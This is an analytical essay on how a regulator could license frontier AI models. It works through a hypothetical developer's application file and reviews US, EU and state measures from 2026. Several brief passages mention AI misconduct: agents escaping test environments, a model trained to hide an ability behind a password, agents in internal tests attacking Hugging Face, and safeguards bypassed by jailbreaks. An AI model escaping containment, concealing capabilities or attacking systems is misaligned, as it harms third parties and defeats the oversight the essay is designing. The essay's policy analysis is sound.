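Suppose an American developer, Larch, plans a model called Larch 7. It wants its own researchers to use the model first, then a group of vetted security firms, and finally the public, who would buy it as an agent that can work unattended for days. Larch needs a regulator's permission for each step. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for such a process, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. With additions from drug, device, nuclear and chemical law, Larch's file would look like this:

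| Part of the file | Borrowed from | Could Larch supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, its safeguards and each intended setting | The technical file for medical devices | Today |
| Results of a standard set of tests | Chemical registration | Today, once officials have fixed the set |
| List of hazards | Device risk management | Known hazards today, but not a complete list |
| Estimate of each risk, compared with a numerical limit | Nuclear safety goals | Roughly and at a cost for cyberattacks, but not for loss of control |
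| Evidence from stages of widening use | Drug trials | At a cost |
| Results from independent testers | British nuclear licensing | At a cost |
| Conditions on who may use the model and how | Restricted drugs such as thalidomide | Today, if Larch runs the model on its own computers |
| Plan for later changes | Device change control plans | Today, for changes it can foresee |
| System for reporting incidents | Drug and device surveillance | Today, for incidents it notices |
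| Means of suspending use | Drug and nuclear law | Today, unless it has published the weights |

### What the licence covers, and when

The FDA licenses a specific molecule, and results from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a frontier model is a fixed product in this sense. Customers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and new software around it can give it new abilities. It is also unclear when a revised model becomes a new one.

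Larch's licence should therefore cover one fixed version of the weights, together with named safeguards, tools and users. If Larch later lets the model rent its own servers, it would need new permission even though the weights are the same. Licensing only the company would not show whether this model is safe, and licensing only particular uses would not cover theft of the model or the company's own experiments with it. Larch would still need a separate certificate for the security of its data centres.

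The process in *Certified Safe* starts before training, when a developer that plans to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must apply for permission. The developer must describe the model and its training data, show how it will protect them, and predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. Suppose Larch predicts that, halfway through training, its model will complete 15 to 20 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. If the model completes 27, Larch has to revise its forecasts and may have to improve security, and officials can pause the run.

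Computing power is a poor long-term test of who must apply. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at the threshold, which would have cost over $150 million in 2024, will cost $1 million by 2028. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models, but lowering it would bring in developers with only a few chips. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, adds that newer models improve by using more computing power while they answer, so regulators may have to look at abilities instead.

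Governments need not start by requiring permission for training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and need prior approval only if the risks grow.

Internal use needs its own permission, since a company can start using a model the day training ends. Google already has a similar rule of its own. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its policy allows large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability only after an internal body has found the safety case adequate. Larch could seek the same approval from a regulator, but officials would struggle to catch a company that skipped this step. *Certified Safe* rates secret internal use as one of the hardest problems for a licensing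 regime and recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report it. A Volkswagen employee, for example, told regulators that the company had programmed its cars to cut emissions only during laboratory tests.

### The list of hazards

Larch can list the well-known hazards. Its model might help criminals break into networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and its agents might escape their test environment. A device manufacturer would also list foreseeable misuse. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

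Carpenter and Ezell think that with frontier AI, people may not be able to imagine the possible events, let alone give them probabilities. Regulators also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials' stress tests of American mortgage companies did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI red teams can likewise test only scenarios that somebody has thought of.

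Aviation offers a partial solution. Aircraft must meet thousands of standard requirements, and officials add special conditions for unusual designs, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* proposes the same approach for AI. If Larch 7 were the first model to hire human contractors by itself, officials would write conditions for that. Officials would still miss hazards that appear only when several ordinary features combine.

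Carpenter and Ezell propose learning from lighter rules first. Under a 1906 law, the US government could remove dangerous drugs from sale but could not block most of them beforehand. Checks before sale came later, and their standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics. Reporting duties for AI could similarly build a record of what goes wrong, and shared test methods would let officials compare models. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that this approach has a serious weakness, because the worst AI harms might leave no chance to correct the rules.

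### How much risk is acceptable

US rules limit the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001. AI developers' own limits are much vaguer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds them mostly qualitative, and says phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon are not precise enough to enforce consistently. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers' safety frameworks never properly answer the question "How safe is safe enough?"

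Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to replace such phrases with expected harm. For each type of attack they calculate:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

They estimate the yearly harm with and without the model and take the difference. Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 attacks of one type each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $1 billion. If public access to Larch 7 raised the number of attempts to 120,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the harm would be $1.8 billion, so the model would add $800 million. They then adjust for access. If vetting customers cut criminals' use of the model to a tenth, the added harm would fall to $80 million.

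Anterola and colleagues calculate that access to a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. The figure depends on their own guesses about how much the model helps attackers, and on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add about $13 billion. However, they take the $1 billion limit from a California law that applies it to the damage from one incident, not a year's total.

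They want the estimate to help regulators choose the level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply, not to decide whether a company may release a model. A model reaches their first such level if it completes the whole 32-step network attack within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because with the interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Failing is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since a model that failed all ten attempts could still succeed up to about 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. A regulator that used this test should ask for many more attempts.

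The method gives no usable number for biological weapons, because there is too little evidence. For AI that speeds up AI research, it measures whether progress has become unusually fast instead of estimating harm. Larch could therefore file a rough range for cyberattacks but no credible probability for biological weapons or loss of control. *Certified Safe* notes that officials might manage without exact probabilities by requiring risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, as British nuclear regulators do. Larch would then have to show which further safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected them.

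### Evidence from stages of widening use

Larch could widen access in stages, as drug companies do in their trials:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Runs | Highest rate of serious failure compatible with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests | Larch's testers | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Internal use | Larch's staff | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Limited release | Vetted firms | 3 million | 1 in a million |
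| General release | The public | No fixed number | |

After the sealed tests, the model might still fail once in 10,000 runs, so internal use could produce 30 serious failures. The limited release could also produce 30, because each stage is ten times as large as the one before. Going step by step lets Larch stop early. At a rate of one in 10,000, the first failure would come after 10,000 runs on average, a thirtieth of the way through internal use. Stopping then protects people if somebody notices the failure quickly and one failure is not itself a catastrophe.

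The later stages also give better evidence than more laboratory tests would, because staff and customers set the model real tasks, which it is less likely to treat as a test. But unlike volunteers in a drug trial, most people whom an escaped agent might harm have not agreed to the risk. Officials should therefore insist on strong containment in the early stages, even though it makes those stages less realistic.

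### Independent tests

Hospitals, universities and funding bodies take part in drug trials, so a company can hardly run one in secret. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI developers' tests have no such outside participants. Larch could run the same test 20 times on its own computers and file only the best result. The company should have to register each important test before running it, along with the result that would count as a failure.

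Officials or auditors also need to run tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders should verify a developer's safety claims using deep but secure access to non-public information. *Certified Safe* would give the regulator the complete model. The regulator's staff would repeat a sample of the company's tests, without saying in advance which ones, and build up their own private set of tests.

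They would also have to make sure that Larch sells the model they tested. A company could swap in another version or train a model to hide an ability until someone types a password. Researchers have proposed identity numbers for models and ways to verify training data, but it is unclear how well these would work against a company trying to cheat.

Outside researchers could help even without access to Larch 7. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring developers to publish small models built in the same way as their large ones, at an estimated cost of about $93,000 each, or around 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Researchers could try out safety methods on a small model, but it would not show abilities that appear only in the large one.

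### Conditions, changes, incidents and suspension

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing capability thresholds set out what a developer must do as its models improve, but barely address which customers may obtain a dangerous ability. A licence could specify those customers. For example, Larch might offer its strongest hacking tools only to vetted security firms and sell everyone else a version that refuses such work. *Certified Safe* proposes an official document that would list every setting in which a model may be used, and using it anywhere else would be illegal.

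Larch can plan for some changes, as device manufacturers do. If users find a way around the model's safeguards, Larch should be able to retrain the model to resist that method, notify the regulator and repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. If Larch wants the agent to work unattended for a month instead of a few days, it should apply again.

The licence would require Larch to report serious incidents and near misses. But officials should not rely too much on promises of further study. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised studies after five years. *Certified Safe* treats regular renewal of licences as unnecessary, but the drug record suggests that Larch's permission should expire if a promised study is late.

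If Larch runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off in minutes. Officials may still hesitate to order this if hospitals and banks depend on the model, so Larch should keep an older approved model ready to take over. The regulator's strongest leverage may be its decision on Larch's next application. A drug company that earns most from its newest products has good reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, and an AI developer has even more reason to do so with its regulator because its models go out of date much faster.

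### Staff, money and time

No agency has licensed frontier models in this way, so any estimate of the cost is largely guesswork. The workload depends on how many models pass the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an early count of 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace, developers would release 36 a year, but the threshold in *Certified Safe* is ten times higher, so fewer models would pass it.

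Suppose the regulator receives 12 applications a year and puts 25 people on each for six months. That takes 150 full-time reviewers. Another 150 people could inspect data centres, investigate incidents, develop tests and run the office. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, and the regulator spends $5 million on computing per application, its budget is $180 million a year, or $15 million per application. With 36 applications and the same 150 other staff, it would need 600 people and $420 million a year.

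The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 staff, and US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would be small by comparison but would still struggle to hire. Only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, according to *Certified Safe*.

Larch's own costs might be:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to prepare the file | 60 people for a year at $500,000 each | $30 million |
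| Sealed tests | 30,000 runs at $100 each | $3 million |
| Monitoring of the next two stages | 3.3 million runs at $2 each | $7 million |
| Outside testers | One contract | $10 million |
| Regulator's fee | Its full cost per application | $15 million |
| Total | | $65 million |

*Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a single frontier model would cost $1 billion by 2027. The application would add 6.5% to that. The delay would cost more. Suppose the sealed tests and internal use take six weeks each, the limited release takes eight, and officials review the results as they arrive. General release would then come 20 weeks after training. If Larch would have spent six weeks on tests anyway, the licence would delay general release by 14 weeks. At $500 million in sales a month, Larch would lose about $1.6 billion, less whatever the vetted firms pay.

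In 2024 *Certified Safe* assumed that a developer releases a new generation every one to two years. Developers have since become much faster. In the list of models that Anterola and colleagues tested their method on, Anthropic's releases came in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, and OpenAI's in February and April 2026. At one release every two and a half months, the existing regimes would compare like this:

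| Review | Usual or minimum time | New models from one developer in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU chemical registration, completeness check | 3 weeks | Fewer than 1 |
| US device clearance, minimum notice | 90 days | About 1 |
| US drug approval | 6 to 10 months | 2 to 4 |
| US nuclear review under the new deadline | 18 months | About 7 |

A drug-style review of every release is therefore unrealistic. A regulator could save time by agreeing the tests while training is still under way, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and by reusing evidence when a new model differs little from an approved one. But reusing too much evidence would let small differences between successive models add up, as happens with medical device clearance in the United States. Experience also shortens reviews. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

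### Published weights

Suppose Larch also wants to publish the weights of Larch 7 so that anyone can download and change them. It could still describe the model and file its test results, but several other parts of the application would become worthless because Larch could not enforce conditions of use, withdraw the model or learn of most incidents, and users could remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow for the possibility of more harm from published weights than from public access to a model on the developer's computers.

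The tests would also have to change. Officials should judge the model after skilled testers have removed its safeguards and trained it further for harmful tasks, since criminals will do the same. For the worst harms, Larch could no longer argue that it would control the model or count on users to leave its good behaviour intact. It would have to show that even a modified version lacks the dangerous ability. Carpenter and Ezell mention early research on models that resist harmful retraining, but leave open how far it can solve the problem.

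Larch might reply that a rival has already published a similar model, so its own release adds little danger. This argument is reasonable when the two models are very similar. But if officials always accept it, companies can use each release to justify a slightly more capable one. Officials should compare the model with those available on a fixed date and add up the small increases since then.

Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers study them and small firms build on them cheaply. A sensible compromise is to require a period of use on Larch's own computers first. If nothing serious happens in that time, even when skilled testers attack a modified copy in a sealed laboratory, the regulator can approve publication. Because the regulator can't correct a mistake after publication, it should want stronger evidence than for any other kind of release.

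### Developers abroad

Harm from a model can cross borders, whereas harm from a drug is limited to the patient who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell worry that developers will move to countries with weaker rules and that thieves or rivals will reproduce a model that a regulator has refused. They therefore think common minimum standards matter much more for AI than for drugs.

An American regulator could forbid cloud companies and other businesses in the United States from offering an unlicensed foreign model. Foreign developers that want American customers would then have a reason to apply for a licence. The ban would not stop training abroad, and it would hardly affect a criminal who downloads the weights. Smaller countries have less leverage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that the Trump administration may treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

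Regulators could also share the work. If Britain accepted the results of American sealed tests, Larch would not have to repeat them, though British officials could still set their own conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Drug law gives some grounds for optimism, because European countries long had weaker rules than the United States but gradually tightened them, contrary to the usual fear of a race to the bottom. But this took decades, and an AI model, unlike a drug, can be copied around the world overnight.

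### When Larch cannot produce the evidence

Larch's file will have gaps, whatever it spends. Because the company has the burden of proof, the regulator could simply refuse. It could also permit a narrower use, or accept weaker evidence in return for stronger safeguards. The choice should depend mainly on how bad a failure could be and whether anyone could reverse it. A regulator might decide as follows:

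| Permission | Main gap in the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use by Larch's staff | How often agents escape their limits | Accept weaker evidence, but keep the riskiest tests physically disconnected from the internet |
| Use by vetted security firms | How well vetting keeps criminals out | Permit for named firms, with logs that officials can inspect |
| Public chatbot without hacking tools | Probability that it helps someone build a biological weapon | Permit only if expert exercises find little added danger after testers get past the safeguards |
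| Public agent that works unattended for days | Rate of serious failure in real use | Refuse until the limited release is complete |
| Published weights | Whether a modified version is dangerous | Refuse |

A stronger safeguard can replace missing evidence only if it would work even if that evidence turned out to be unfavourable. Disconnecting a test meets this condition, but using a closely related model as a monitor does not.

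The hardest decision is whether to approve the public chatbot. Expert exercises are much weaker evidence than a probability, and one success by a terrorist could kill many people. But if officials refused every model that somebody could imagine causing a disaster, they would never approve any. Carpenter and Ezell caution against this, and say that regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger, which here might include screening orders for synthetic DNA. If such defences are weak, the case for refusing is stronger, even though Larch has no control over them.

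If the regulator refuses a licence, it should tell Larch what evidence would change the decision, as drug regulators do. Limited permission also needs an end date, because otherwise Larch could earn money from the vetted firms for years without finishing the tests.

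## What governments now require before a frontier model is released

No American or European law requires developers to get official permission before releasing a frontier model. But in the summer of 2026, the US government decided when the public could use models from two leading developers. This is the closest thing yet to a trial of an AI licensing office.

### The voluntary order and the export controls

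In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In May the White House drafted an order that would let the government examine such a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave other trusted partners access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a limit of 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Early access is meant partly to help these partners protect critical infrastructure.

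The administration presented the order as a partnership with industry. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to stifle it with burdensome regulation. The order directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also states that it should not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

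Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences, and that the United States had never applied such controls directly to a model's weights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic said this was so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone.

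Another private organisation had claimed it could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials, who had assured it the model was safe. According to Cato, the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. Anthropic negotiated in private, and some weeks later Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which pass more requests to weaker models.

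Britain's AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a jailbreak alone does not explain the decision. Officials may have thought this jailbreak was unusually easy or gave access to unusually dangerous abilities. But they published no threshold, so other developers could not tell how strong their safeguards had to be.

### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

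OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

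The 12-day wait was shorter than even Europe's completeness check for a chemical, so official clearance need not take months. However, the public did not learn what officials had examined or what result would have made them refuse.

The clearance also did not address the risks of internal use, because officials had been negotiating only over public access. A few days later, agents in OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and other models attacked Hugging Face. Even a more thorough review of the public product might have missed this problem, which supports requiring separate permission for internal use.

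### The unpublished framework and the September accord

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

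On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

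| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

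The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. They may have little to audit at first, because the companies have an extra month to write the standards. Like these auditors, a European notified body is hired by the company it checks, but it checks products against requirements that legislators wrote.

### Two critics who want different laws

Cato and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, both conclude that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. Both object that its standards are secret and that companies have no proper way to appeal.

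Cato dislikes all licensing because it expects officials to favour some companies and punish others. But it points out that an agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within the powers Congress gave it. The White House has taken on a similar role without those limits, which Cato considers worse than formal licensing. Cato adds that a company cannot prepare for a penalty nobody has mentioned, such as export controls before June.

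The Center for American Progress is more worried about what a president could do with this power. In its hypothetical examples, a president gives one political party early access to a new model, or holds back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which his family has invested. The centre has one real reason for suspicion, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". But the centre accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them.

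Cato and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to act. Cato wants a law that covers only significant risks and puts regulators under firm constitutional checks. The Center for American Progress wants a law that sets broader safety requirements for developers and clearly authorizes the government to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

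It is unclear from the events of 2026 whether the government treated the two companies equally. Anthropic lost its models for weeks, while OpenAI waited 12 days for a full release. Officials may have been punishing a company they disliked, or they may have had stronger evidence against Fable. Written reasons would have let outsiders judge. The episode is better evidence against secret clearance than against licensing by statute. But it supports one of the opponents' general fears, because within ten days the government went from disclaiming any power over releases to using it.

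### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, which first appeared in July.

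| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What standard applies | The conditions for official approval | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who may block release | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government, if a model is dangerous |
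| What follows from failure | The developer may not release the model | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | In the July version, daily fines and, for wilful breach of an emergency order, prosecution |

MONITOR is a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It also follows from the idea that independent monitors should work within AI companies and report the risks they find, an idea Schiff (2026) praised in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

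SAFE AI goes further on both testing and liability. Its evaluators would test a model before release and also before the company used it internally, the setting in which OpenAI's agents escaped. If a model still attacked another company, the developer would be liable to the victim, which would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim than it has under existing law. Legislators would need to settle whether a careful developer could escape liability. If reasonable precautions were a defence, the rule would be close to Slabe's offence, though in civil law. Without that defence, it would be closer to Weil's proposal.

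The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Drug regulators have no comparable power, because companies do not use one new medicine to invent the next.

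*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors, said developers should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for one developer to release about seven models at the recent pace.

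### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

The first version of FRONTIER had Republican and Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July. Its lead Republican, Jay Obernolte, has not joined the revised bill. The July version is still useful because it details how private testers and an emergency power could work together.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, developers' duties under the Act increase with their size. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report on it by the time of release. Those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must hire a government-licensed verification organisation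 to assess their precautions continuously.

The verifier asks whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Like drug law, this test counts benefits, so it can permit a large risk. A model with a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion a year, but it would pass if it brought $50 billion a year in benefits. An American nuclear regulator would not count those benefits, and the limit of one in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for the worst risks would rule the model out.

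The developer chooses its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. To counter this, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems. But the penalty applies only if somebody discovers the failure, and a rare danger could stay hidden for years.

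A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
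3. Each order must state its reasons and what the developer has to do to end it.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has the burden of proof, and can then go to court.

These rules would supply most of what Cato and the Center for American Progress found missing in June. They would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under them, the government could not have used export controls against Fable on that ground, although it might have cited another, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival. A reported jailbreak could have justified a restriction under the rules only if it pointed to a disaster on the scale the bill defines.

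The drawback of this fairness is that the model stays available unless the government makes its case, just as a chemical in Europe stays available until officials restrict it. Even a temporary order could harm the developer, since the model may no longer be its newest after 90 days.

The July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. A Senate draft from September, which combined a duty of care with a power to block models, would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

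The bills' prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee that would take work from their own. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump.

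### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act. It has two separate systems of rules because legislators drafted it for particular uses of AI and then, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, scrambled to add rules for generative models.

The first covers high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who can borrow money. The provider has to manage the risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It then carries out a conformity assessment, applies the CE mark and, for most such uses, registers the system in an EU database. The provider does the assessment itself for most of the uses the Act lists, but some biometric systems need a notified body, and AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing checks.

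Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready.

The second system covers general-purpose models, and its duties took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The developer does not need anyone's approval to release the model, but it must test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the serious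 risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and checks each model against that level. The code requires the developer to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer must normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, and must not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

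The developer therefore sets its own criteria, as a device manufacturer does, but unlike a notified body assessing a pacemaker, the AI Office does not have to review them before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

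The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, as EU chemicals law exempts some product research. This exemption would probably have covered the research model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. But a developer's duties continue for a model already on sale in Europe, so two models in the same test could fall under different rules.

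### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that require large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows a year later, and neither requires official approval before a model is released.

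The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft and notes that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that exposes five datasets does not fit easily into either category, which is partly why these laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. The July FRONTIER Act would have made loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt.

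### Which kind of rule each measure is

| Measure | Closest type | Does the developer need permission before release? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls and the staged release of GPT-5.6 | Approval, without a licensing statute | In practice, yes |
| September accord | Voluntary outside audit, a weak form of conformity assessment | No |
| MONITOR | Approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI | Approval combined with liability after harm | It must pass government tests |
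| FRONTIER, July version | Registration, with conformity assessment for the largest developers | No, but the government can stop a model in an emergency |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Conformity assessment | Usually only the provider's own assessment |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Registration, with a duty to reduce risk | No |
| State laws | Registration, mostly through public reports | No |

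The European and state rules are weaker than chemical registration in one respect, because they largely let AI developers choose their own tests. Two companies can therefore both comply with the law and still publish results that nobody can compare.
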